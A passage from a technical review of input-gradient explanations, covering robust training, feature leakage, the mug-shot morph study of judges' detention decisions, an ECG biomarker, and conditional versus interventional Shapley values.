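- With an intermediate amount, the response to normal perturbations had fallen below the response to tangent ones, which had hardly changed. Gradients were most similar to the diffusion model's here. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime "Bayes-aligned".
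- With excessive robust training, the response to tangent perturbations fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar to the diffusion model's again.

The last regime corresponds to the weights (0.09, 0) in the linear example. Because of this regime, more robustness is not always better, even when readable gradients are the only goal.

The experiment supports the predicted trend, but a network can be past the crossing point between the first two regimes and still have a mostly normal gradient. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the normal perturbations spread over 2,944 directions and the tangent ones over only 128. If a network responds equally to small perturbations of both kinds, about 96% of its gradient's squared length is still off the manifold, the share expected by chance. For half of the squared length to be tangent, the response to tangent perturbations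 would have to be almost five times as large as the response to normal ones.

### An irrelevant object in the image

The signal manifold matters because an image can contain things that have nothing to do with its label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built BlockMNIST to study this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other always contains the same pattern of lines in a square. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the predictions. The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

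Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold could in principle remove this error. The pattern never changes shape, so small changes to it are unrealistic and therefore normal to the manifold. But if the second block contained a random handwritten letter instead, slight changes to the letter would be realistic, and projection would keep any gradient on it, even if letters were irrelevant to the label. In such cases, the gradient needs to be restricted to fewer directions than the data manifold allows.

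The same point limits an experiment by Srinivas and colleagues, who placed a letter A above or below each digit. An adversarially trained network responded far less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger than in an ordinary network. Since the letter was always the same A, noise on it was off the data manifold as well as the signal manifold. Varying the letter would have separated the two hypotheses better.

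Shah and colleagues propose that ordinary gradients highlight the pattern because of "feature leakage", in which the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, ordinary gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. In its simplest form, an input has ten coordinates, all zero except one of the first five, which is the label (1 or −1). One infinitely wide network that separates the classes by the widest margin has equally large derivatives at all five possible label positions.

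A small calculation shows how robustness can prevent this leakage. A classifier that sums the first five coordinates is correct on every input, and its gradient is 1 at all five. But if an attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.35, a sum of 1 can fall to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips the prediction. A classifier that counts only the part of each value beyond ±0.35 is safe, because the real signal falls to 0.65 and still contributes 0.30, while the other four coordinates contribute nothing. Its gradient is 1 at the real signal and 0 elsewhere. As this predicts, the networks that Shah and colleagues trained against shifts of 0.35 had gradients that picked out the right coordinate. They leave open how adversarial training prevents leakage in larger networks.

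The sum's gradient is correct, since a signal at any of the five positions would change the sum's output. It just doesn't show which coordinate decided this prediction.

Shah and colleagues also tested photographs. They ranked pixels by gradient size, then trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. With rankings from ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. With rankings from robust networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy, and stronger adversarial training widened the gap. This test measures how well a new network can predict the label from the kept pixels, but the original network may have relied on different pixels.

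### Direct alignment and larger models

Researchers can also train classifiers explicitly for gradient alignment. Peng and colleagues did so for face recognition but lost some accuracy. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that the connection between robustness and readable gradients holds in both directions, since classifiers trained to have readable gradients became more robust to attacks. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment objective from the loss used in randomized smoothing, so the two approaches may be more similar than they look.

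Recent work extends robust training to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. According to *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), adversarial training gives CLIP gradients that one can follow in pixel space to generate an image of what a text describes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) produces explanations with a robust CLIP encoder by starting from random images and adjusting the pixels until the encoder's features match those of a given picture. The resulting images keep the content but are sometimes mirrored, which suggests that the encoder barely distinguishes left from right.

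Readable gradients can also help an attacker. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that the gradients of more robust face models show more recognisable facial structure, and links robustness to greater vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct faces.

### The price of a different model

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of different lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A network trained without these perturbations had an accuracy of 92.20%.

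| Perturbation length | Robust network, unaltered images | Robust network, attacked images | Ordinary network, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 91.77% | 84.70% | 45.60% |
| 0.31 | 88.38% | 68.69% | 8.80% |
| 1.25 | 75.75% | 39.76% | 3.30% |

Making a classifier mildly robust lowers its accuracy only slightly, and with few training examples adversarial training can even improve accuracy. On harder tasks the loss of accuracy can be severe. The ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate pictures was only 45% accurate. The loss may shrink with scale. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained CLIP adversarially from the start of pretraining, rather than briefly afterwards, and reports that the model could still handle tasks it had not been trained for.

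Tsipras and colleagues also prove that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In their example, one strong feature equals the label (1 or −1) 95% of the time, and each of, say, 10,000 weak features equals 0.04 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse that average by shifting every weak feature by 0.08. Adversarial training against such shifts produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, so its gradient is zero for all the weak features, and its accuracy is 95% whether or not it is attacked.

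The robust classifier's gradient is easy to read because it points to a single feature. The more accurate classifier averages the 10,000 weak features, so its gradient has the same value at each of them and singles none out. That gradient still correctly shows which features the classifier uses, all of which the robust classifier's gradient omits. Projection would not reduce the number of features to examine, since the weak features vary in real data and carry information about the label.

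A hospital that deploys a robust network can therefore use the network's gradients to explain its decisions, but the network will be less accurate than an ordinary one. If the hospital keeps the ordinary network and trains a robust one only to get clearer pictures, those pictures explain the robust network, which makes none of the hospital's decisions.

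## Using constrained gradients to discover unknown features

In most of the experiments so far, people already knew which features should matter. Anyone can tell a nine from a four, for example, so researchers could judge a counterfactual by looking at it. But sometimes a network predicts an outcome from a feature nobody has named, and a constrained gradient can help people identify it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used one in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* to study how defendants' faces relate to judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial.

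### A network that predicts judges

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected 51,751 such cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a convolutional network on 22,696 of them to predict, from the mug shot alone, whether the judge jailed the defendant, rather than how the defendant would behave. They evaluated it on another 9,604 cases, in which judges jailed 23.3% of defendants.

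The network's predictions are modestly accurate. Given one jailed and one released defendant, chosen at random, it assigns the higher risk of jail to the jailed one 62.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.625). A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780. Guessing gives 0.5, so the face alone provides 45% of the fuller model's improvement over chance. It provides 27% of that model's R², the share of variation explained. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between defendants facing violent and nonviolent charges was only 4.8 points.

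Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the network had only learned known influences. They gathered data on gender, age, race and skin tone, and asked people to rate the faces for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants the judge had jailed. Together, these factors explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained 20%. After controlling for all of them, the predictions were still almost as strongly related to judges' decisions. The remaining 78% was therefore not just noise, and the network had detected something in the faces that the known features did not cover.

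Judges may be reading real risk from the face. The network's predictions correlate with rearrest, but the correlation would have to be nearly twice as strong to explain the judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making errors. The evidence is incomplete because they could measure rearrest only among released defendants, and police may also react to faces.

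### From saliency maps to morphs

Ludwig and Mullainathan first tested explanation methods on age, which anyone can recognise in a photograph. They trained a network to predict age from mug shots and drew its saliency map. The map highlighted almost everything, because almost every part of a face changes with age. Even a more selective map would not have shown how those parts must change. Saliency maps have the same limit in the circles and squares example of Dombrowski and colleagues.

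Changing an image along the gradient shows how the image has to change to alter the prediction. But when Ludwig and Mullainathan followed the raw gradient, the predicted age changed and the picture stopped looking like a face. They therefore trained a GAN on the mug shots and took the steps in its latent space, which produced a realistic face that looked older. They call such an altered image a morph. Because they started from random latent codes instead of real photographs, they needed no encoder and did not have to publish pictures of people who had been arrested.

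A simpler, flat model of the faces, built from the nine main directions in which the mug shots vary, explained 62% of the variation but gave little insight. Real faces do not form a flat subspace, and the pixel-by-pixel average of two faces does not look like a face.

It is hard to discover which feature matters by comparing real mug shots of jailed and released defendants, because two real faces differ in too many ways. Suppose faces vary in 20 independent yes-or-no features and only one affects the decision. A jailed and a released defendant will then differ in about ten features on average, and a viewer can't tell which one matters. A morph, by contrast, is meant to differ from its original only in what changes the prediction.

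### Finding a name for the difference

The morphs still need interpreting, and Ludwig and Mullainathan did not trust themselves to do it. They feared that the pictures might work like the inkblots of a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever they bring to them. They therefore left the naming to strangers:

1. Create pairs of synthetic faces that differ in the predicted outcome.
2. Show the pairs to paid online participants, who guess which face has the higher prediction. Reveal the answer after each guess and pay a small bonus for correct ones.
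3. Ask the participants to describe the difference in their own words.
4. Have research assistants with no other role in the project sort the descriptions into categories.
5. Ask a new group of people to rate real mug shots for the feature that the first group named.
6. Test whether these ratings correlate with the network's predictions for the same mug shots.

The last two steps do not involve the generator or the gradient. If the generator had added an attractive but irrelevant detail to the morphs, viewers might have named it, but ratings of that detail in real photographs should have been unrelated to the predictions.

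In a trial with age as the hidden feature, participants saw 50 pairs of age morphs and were told only that the images in each pair differed in some feature. After ten practice pairs, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions concerned age or hair colour. The procedure can therefore convey a familiar feature that the network predicts almost perfectly, but detention is much less familiar and the network predicts it much less accurately.

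In one example, morphing a face raised its predicted detention risk from 13% to 41%. The 54 participants who saw such pairs of morphed faces did little better than chance at first, but reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. With pairs of real mug shots, people had guessed correctly only 51.4% of the time, even after practice.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of morphing. With real pairs, the correct answer was the judge's actual decision, which even the network predicts poorly. The real pairs also matched on gender, race and age, which removed the strongest cue. With morphs, the correct answer was the network's own prediction, which differed widely between the faces. A fairer test would use pairs of real mug shots with equally different predictions and score the guesses against those predictions. This would separate the benefit of the morphs from the benefit of a less noisy correct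 answer.

The descriptions are stronger evidence, because nearly 40% of participants named a similar feature, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call "well-groomed". Typical words were "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Participants who had seen mostly different pairs also tended to agree, so the result did not depend on a few unusual images.

Another 343 people then rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. In the evaluation cases, the ratings explained only 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions (R² = 0.0247). Predicted risk was 1.74 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in grooming. This relationship hardly changed after controlling for the known features.

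Part of the weakness comes from the ratings. Two people's ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14. The evaluation images had about 11 ratings each, so their average has a reliability of about 0.64 by the standard formula. Even with perfect ratings, the R² would be only about 0.04.

### Holding the first feature constant

Repeating the procedure would probably produce "well-groomed" again, so the second round needed morphs that changed the predicted risk but not the grooming. The obvious method is to remove from the detention gradient the part that points along the gradient of predicted grooming. If $g_m$ and $g_h$ are these two gradients in latent space, the step direction is

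$$g_\perp = g_m - \frac{g_m \cdot g_h}{g_h \cdot g_h} \, g_h .$$

For example, if $g_m = (-2, 1)$ and $g_h = (1, 0)$, the remaining direction is $(0, 1)$. A small step along it raises the predicted risk without changing the predicted grooming.

However, this method keeps only the *predicted* grooming constant. The network's grooming predictions were off by an average of 0.63 points on the nine-point scale, and a morph takes hundreds of steps. Poor grooming raises the predicted risk, so these errors would tend to lead the search to scruffier faces with the same predicted grooming. Having people rate every intermediate face would solve this but take far too long.

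Ludwig and Mullainathan instead changed the training data. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating, and trained a new detention network on the matched cases. Grooming could no longer help separate the two groups, so training did little to make the new network respond to it. They also matched on skin tone because it correlated with grooming. Each new feature makes good matches harder to find, and they leave open how many rounds are possible.

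The new morphs ranged in predicted risk from 7% to 27%. Some still showed slight differences in grooming and perhaps age. About 22% of the comments from 52 new participants mentioned a fuller or wider face, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call "heavy-faced". Defendants with heavier faces had lower predicted risk. The gradient for this round came from a different network, but the ratings also correlated with the original network's predictions, with an R² of 0.0384. The second feature therefore explained more than the first although fewer people noticed it, which means the order of discovery depends partly on what viewers notice.

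Together, the known features and the two new ones explain 27% of the variation in the original network's predictions, up from 22% before.

### Do judges respond to the same features?

A feature could correlate with the network's predictions without being related to judges' decisions, because some of the variation in the predictions is error. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore compared the ratings with the judges' actual decisions. A negative coefficient below means judges jailed defendants less often when the defendants had more of the feature.

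| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| R² with the network's prediction | 0.0247 | 0.0384 |
| R² with judges' decisions | 0.0021 | 0.0042 |
| Gap in jailing between top and bottom quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |
| Coefficient for judges' decisions, feature alone | −0.0198 | −0.0234 |
| Coefficient with the other features included | −0.0100 | −0.0218 |

Both gaps are larger than the 4.8-point gap between violent and nonviolent charges. The R² values are tiny because judges' decisions are very hard to predict from a face, and even the network explains only about 3% of their variation.

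The claim that known features do not account for the discoveries is much stronger for "heavy-faced" than for grooming, although fewer viewers named "heavy-faced". Its coefficient barely changes when the regression includes the other features. The coefficient for grooming falls by half and has only borderline statistical significance, probably because grooming overlaps with how competent or attractive a person looks.

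Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 cases and did not use them until the journal had accepted the article. The main findings were similar in those cases. This matters because researchers who try many models on the same data can end up with results that hold only in that data.

**Did people in the courts already know about these features?** Fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society looked at pairs of mug shots and guessed whom the judge had jailed. Their 360 guesses were about as informative as the network's predictions. Each had an R² of about 0.017 alone, and together they reached 0.034, so the two seemed to draw on different information. When asked what mattered in a defendant's appearance, a few staff members mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The sample is small, and the answers suggest that the idea that grooming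 matters was unusual among the staff but not unknown.

Grooming and facial fullness might correlate with judges' decisions only because they are signs of something else, such as drug use, poor mental health or poverty. Controlling for drug arrests, and for raters' impressions of mental health and socioeconomic status, did not remove the correlations. In another experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly morphed synthetic faces to have more or less of one feature and gave each face a random charge and criminal record. Online participants then chose which of two defendants to jail.

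Participants were more likely to choose the worse-groomed and the less heavy-faced defendants. The effects were as large as that of moving a defendant up by 4 percentile points (for grooming) or 6 (for heaviness) in predicted risk of rearrest. Because the faces were random, these effects cannot come from differences in criminal record or from well-groomed people speaking more confidently in court. But the participants were not judges, and a morph towards better grooming may also change other things about a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that only a field experiment could settle the question, and present the two features as hypotheses worth testing.

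### What the generator contributed

The study is good evidence that strangers can name a feature from constrained morphs and that the name can hold up on real photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the constraint was necessary. The article compares raw and constrained morphs using one example of each, for age. Its viewing experiments used only constrained morphs and real mug shots, so they do not measure how well people would do with raw morphs or saliency maps. People are unlikely to notice grooming in a picture that no longer looks like a face, but raw gradients might work better with other kinds of data.

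The morphs can show a feature only if the generator can vary it. The generator must also map nearby codes to faces that look alike to people. Otherwise, even a short step along the gradient could change the face in many irrelevant ways, and the morphs would lose their advantage over real pairs.

Ludwig and Mullainathan are less worried about adversarial examples, which they say are rare in nature and usually made deliberately. This argument is weak because people usually make such examples by following a gradient, and searching in latent space does not rule them out. The better defence is that participants learned to read the morphs, and the features they named then predicted the network's output on real photographs. Participants were still wrong about a third of the time after 30 pairs, so some morphs may have differed mainly in ways they could not see.

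People can also name only what they already have a concept for. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a procedure like theirs could not have produced an entirely new concept such as gravity.

### A new sign in heart tracings

A network can outperform doctors without anyone learning what it detects. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, whose network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians did. The study could not isolate the physical defects responsible.

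In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (2026), Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, including Mullainathan, went further by morphing electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. According to Scientific American, they trained a standard 64-layer network on more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 patients in Sweden, matched to death certificates. The network flagged about 2.2% of patients as high risk.

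They then used a generative model of the tracings to see what changed as the predicted risk rose. Patient Care (2026), a magazine for doctors, describes two visible signs. One was axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity, which doctors already look for. The other was a new sign, a slur at the end of the R wave (the tall spike in each heartbeat) in lead aVL, one of the standard views of the heart.

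This is in some ways a more convincing use of the method than the mug shots. The outcome is death rather than a human judgment, and a doctor can look for a slurred wave without rating anything as vague as grooming. But the slur may accompany the underlying disease without causing deaths, and Patient Care says the findings should not yet change practice. The network first needs testing on future patients and in randomised trials.

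### Discovery without morphs

In *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a methods lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Dell and Rambachan (2026) retell the mug-shot study but know of no clear case in which anyone has similarly morphed text along a trained predictor to find new features. They explain that a language model can represent a document as a point in a vector space, but moving in one direction there usually changes several concepts at once. Asking a language model to rewrite the document does not help either, because the request would have to name the feature the researcher is trying to discover.

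Researchers who work with text therefore compare real documents. In one study from the lecture, Baron and colleagues (2026) used the notes of child protection investigators in Michigan to train a model to predict whether the investigators would open a case against a family. They grouped cases that had similar risk according to administrative records, then selected the notes with the highest and lowest predictions in each group. A language model identified five themes in these notes, including evidence of injury and evidence of adequate care. The best investigators recorded evidence of adequate care 10.1 percentage points more often than the others, which suggests that they looked harder for facts in the family's favour.

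Dell and Rambachan compare such results by their completeness, the share of a predictive model's advantage over a naive guess that the named features recover:

$$C = \frac{\text{performance of named features} - \text{naive performance}}{\text{performance of full model} - \text{naive performance}}.$$

They report about 84% for the five themes in the case notes. For the mug shots, they report 27% and conclude that most of the network's signal is still unnamed. But the 84% is for predicting the actual decision, measured by AUC, while the 27% is for reproducing the network's predictions, including their errors. In the mug-shot study, a regression on all the named features, old and new, predicts judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.601, against 0.625 for the network. This gives a completeness of 81%, although the regression has a slight advantage because it was fitted to the same cases. On the same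 measure, the known demographic and psychological features alone reach about 69%, so the two discoveries and the human guesses add about 12 points.

The lecture also includes a reanalysis of 2,951 survey answers about the causes of inflation. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that tries to separate the concepts mixed together in a vector. A language model then names the concepts that best predict people's inflation expectations. Twenty named concepts recovered 51% of the predictive gain that the original researchers had obtained from 479 hand-coded features. Some, such as blaming President Biden by nickname, did not closely match any hand-coded feature.

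These methods need no generator and no gradient with respect to the input, so constrained gradients are only one way to find new features. Dell and Rambachan note that researchers have hardly begun to compare the methods systematically. Automated naming also makes chance findings more likely, because a language model can easily propose thousands of features. In one pipeline that Dell and Rambachan cite, only 13 of 3,296 candidates remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

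## Whether a constrained explanation is still true to the model

A constrained gradient can assign importance to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from the readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ of two thermometers that have always agreed. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it ignores the second thermometer, and its input gradient is (1, 0). All the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and projecting the gradient orthogonally onto that line gives (½, ½). The second thermometer now gets half the credit, although changing its reading would not affect the output.

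The model $g(x) = x_2$ ignores the first thermometer instead. Its gradient is (0, 1), and the projection is again (½, ½). Nobody could tell $f$ from $g$ using real data, because the two models give the same output whenever the readings match.

If the first thermometer breaks and its reading rises by 10 degrees while the second stays the same, $f$ rises by 10 and $g$ does not change. The raw gradients predict both results correctly, but the projected gradient incorrectly predicts a rise of 5 for each model. If the room warms by 10 degrees, both readings rise, and the raw and projected gradients all correctly predict a rise of 10. The projected gradient is therefore faithful to how the model responds to realistic changes, but not to how it computes its output. How much this matters depends on whether the two readings will ever differ.

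The part of the gradient that projection removes may be an accident of training, which is one argument for removing it. Any model with weights $(½ + c, \; ½ - c)$ makes the same predictions on these data. Gradient descent leaves $c$ at its random starting value, so retraining could reverse the ranking of the two thermometers. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can also set $c$ deliberately. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, the raw gradient is faithful to each trained model but unstable, while the projection is stable because it ranks the two inputs equally.

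This defence is limited because accidental weights still affect the output. With $c = 3$, if only the first thermometer drifts upwards, the output rises by 3.5 degrees for every degree of drift. Whoever maintains the system needs to know that, however the weight arose.

### The same dispute over Shapley values

Researchers have argued about this example mostly in connection with Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution that comes from game theory. The inputs join a team one at a time, and each input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when it joins, over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, and there are $d$ inputs, then

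$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The dispute is over how to fill in the unknown inputs. Conditional (or on-manifold) Shapley values draw them from real cases that share the known values, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, where $S$ is the set of known inputs. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the data without regard to the known values, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown inputs. This can combine parts of different cases into an input that never occurs. The two definitions agree in general only if the inputs are independent.

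Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a version of the example in which both inputs are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability, and the model is again $f(x) = x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 1 | ½ |
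| Both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. In real data, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the conditional expectation is 1. The conditional Shapley values are therefore ¼ for each input, an even split like the projected gradient's. The interventional values are ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, the same proportions as in the raw gradient.

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional values with a causal argument. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the algorithm's inputs, which are the numbers that represent those properties. The properties may influence one another, but an explanation of the algorithm concerns only how the inputs affect the output. Setting one input does not change the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. Conditioning on an input instead mixes its effect with the effects of everything correlated with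 it.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend the conditional values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They object that interventional values depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic combinations of features, which training does not constrain. To demonstrate the problem, they generated data with 20 features that normally all have about the same value. In the outliers, the first five features have the opposite value from the rest. They trained a detector that found every outlier, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. The interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values made far fewer errors.

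This is an especially hard case for interventional values. The detector looks for broken correlations, and combining parts of different cases breaks them.

In another experiment, closer to a real audit, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The copy made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet its interventional value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. The conditional values were similar for the two networks. An auditor who relied on the interventional value would conclude that the copy had stopped using sex, although almost none of its decisions had changed. Presumably it had learned to infer sex from other inputs. The conditional value can't show whether a network uses sex directly or infers it, which matters to an engineer trying to remove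 the dependence.

### Auditing a model and learning about the world

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither definition is right in general. They recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world, and give an example of each.

In the first experiment, they trained a model on loan records to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. The test favours that ranking because, like the interventional definition, it changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. If a real applicant's income rose, other inputs would probably change too.

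For the other example, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the measurements for 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because these values also assigned importance to genes the model had dropped. A scientist choosing genes for further tests would want this ranking, even though it misdescribes the model.

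Conditional values are more useful than interventional values for some audits, however. Chen and colleagues also predicted five-year mortality in 25,535 people from four inputs that did not include body mass index (BMI). The conditional values still attributed some of the prediction to BMI, because it correlates with inputs that the model did use. This is wrong as a description of the formula, but they point out that it can reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers left out. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats the people it actually assesses should therefore look at conditional values or a projected gradient. The raw gradient and interventional values are more relevant when the concern is faulty sensors, tampering or a change in the population.

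Conditional values are also limited in science, because sharing credit among correlated features does not show which of them has an effect. Experiments can separate the features, but *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that this can take a large number of trials. For two features with correlation $\rho$ in a simple Gaussian model, it proves a lower bound on the number of trials that grows as $1/(1-\rho)^2$, so raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100.

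Chen and colleagues also avoided the conflict by replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared weights and so spreads weight across correlated genes. Interventional values then recovered more of the true genes than they had with Lasso. Fitting the model took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours. In the thermometer example, a small penalty on squared weights gives weights of almost exactly (½, ½), because these have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that add up to 1. The raw gradient then already lies along the data, and it correctly predicts what happens if one thermometer breaks. As with robust training, the model being explained is no longer the original one.

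The choice of definition may matter less to the people who use the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. No kind reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, but conditional values raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58% compared with no explanation.

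### A compromise restricted to realistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in the unknown inputs as the interventional definition does, then discards any combination outside a region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S), \; X \in Z].$$

The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the inputs in $S$ to these values, rather than observing them.

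Taufiq and colleagues first tested ManifoldShap on two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. An explanation counted as wrong if it gave the second input more credit. Interventional values were never wrong, ManifoldShap was wrong for 4% of 500 data points, and conditional values were wrong for more than 30%. They then changed the model so that it also used the second input, but only outside the realistic region. Interventional values were now wrong for more than half of the points and ManifoldShap for about 10%, the lowest rate of any method they tested.

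Next, Taufiq and colleagues built a model that classified criminal defendants by race alone, but switched to two irrelevant inputs whenever the data looked unrealistic. ManifoldShap ranked race highest for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant input highest. Interventional values ranked an irrelevant input highest more often than race. Conditional values did too, because they had been computed on data in which the irrelevant inputs correlated with race by design. The set-up helped ManifoldShap because the model switched inputs at the boundary of $Z$, the region ManifoldShap used, and a real auditor would have to guess where that boundary was.

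Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in the size of $Z$. A larger region brings the result closer to the interventional values but makes it easier to manipulate. ManifoldShap can also separate two inputs only to the extent that real data separate them, so it fails when inputs are exact duplicates. In the binary example, when $x_2 = 1$, the only realistic value of $x_1$ is also 1, so ManifoldShap gives each input ¼, as the conditional definition does.

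### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

It is tempting to assume that the speckle in a raw gradient is off the manifold because people can't read it. But a pattern can be invisible to people and still vary in real data, and a pattern that never occurs in real data can be perfectly visible:

| | Varies in real data | Absent from real data |
|---|---|---|
| **People can see it** | Hair colour in portraits | A sticker planted to trigger an error |
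| **People cannot see it** | Faint patterns that predict the label | Noise that affects only leftover starting weights |

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that classifiers can learn a great deal from faint patterns alone. Their experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on labelled images.
2. Pick a new class for each training image.
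3. Alter the image very slightly, until the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Relabel the image with the new class.
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Yet the new networks classified ordinary test images far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

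| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a new class that depends on the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most convincing. If every dog gets the label "cat", learning from the visible features would make the network call dogs cats and do worse on the test images, so its success must come from the slight alterations. But with random labels, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alterations had strengthened a little.

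The new network could succeed only if the same faint patterns also occur in unaltered images and differ between classes. The patterns therefore vary within real data, so a gradient that points to them is not simply off-manifold noise. Projecting the gradient onto the true tangent space would keep the part that points to them wherever an image can realistically change in that direction.

Some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes at least some adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then interfere with each other, so an attacker can affect one by changing many unrelated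 ones, and the combined change looks like noise. Speckle in a gradient could come from any of these sources, and its appearance does not show which.

Researchers also disagree about what the predictive patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a good constrained explanation might make some of them visible. Either way, the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that a classifier can rely on patterns that people do not notice, and a faithful explanation has to include them.

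### What the generator leaves out

A generative model can omit patterns that belong to the data. If a VAE smooths them away, for example, projecting the gradient onto the VAE's learned manifold removes the classifier's response to those patterns along with the noise.

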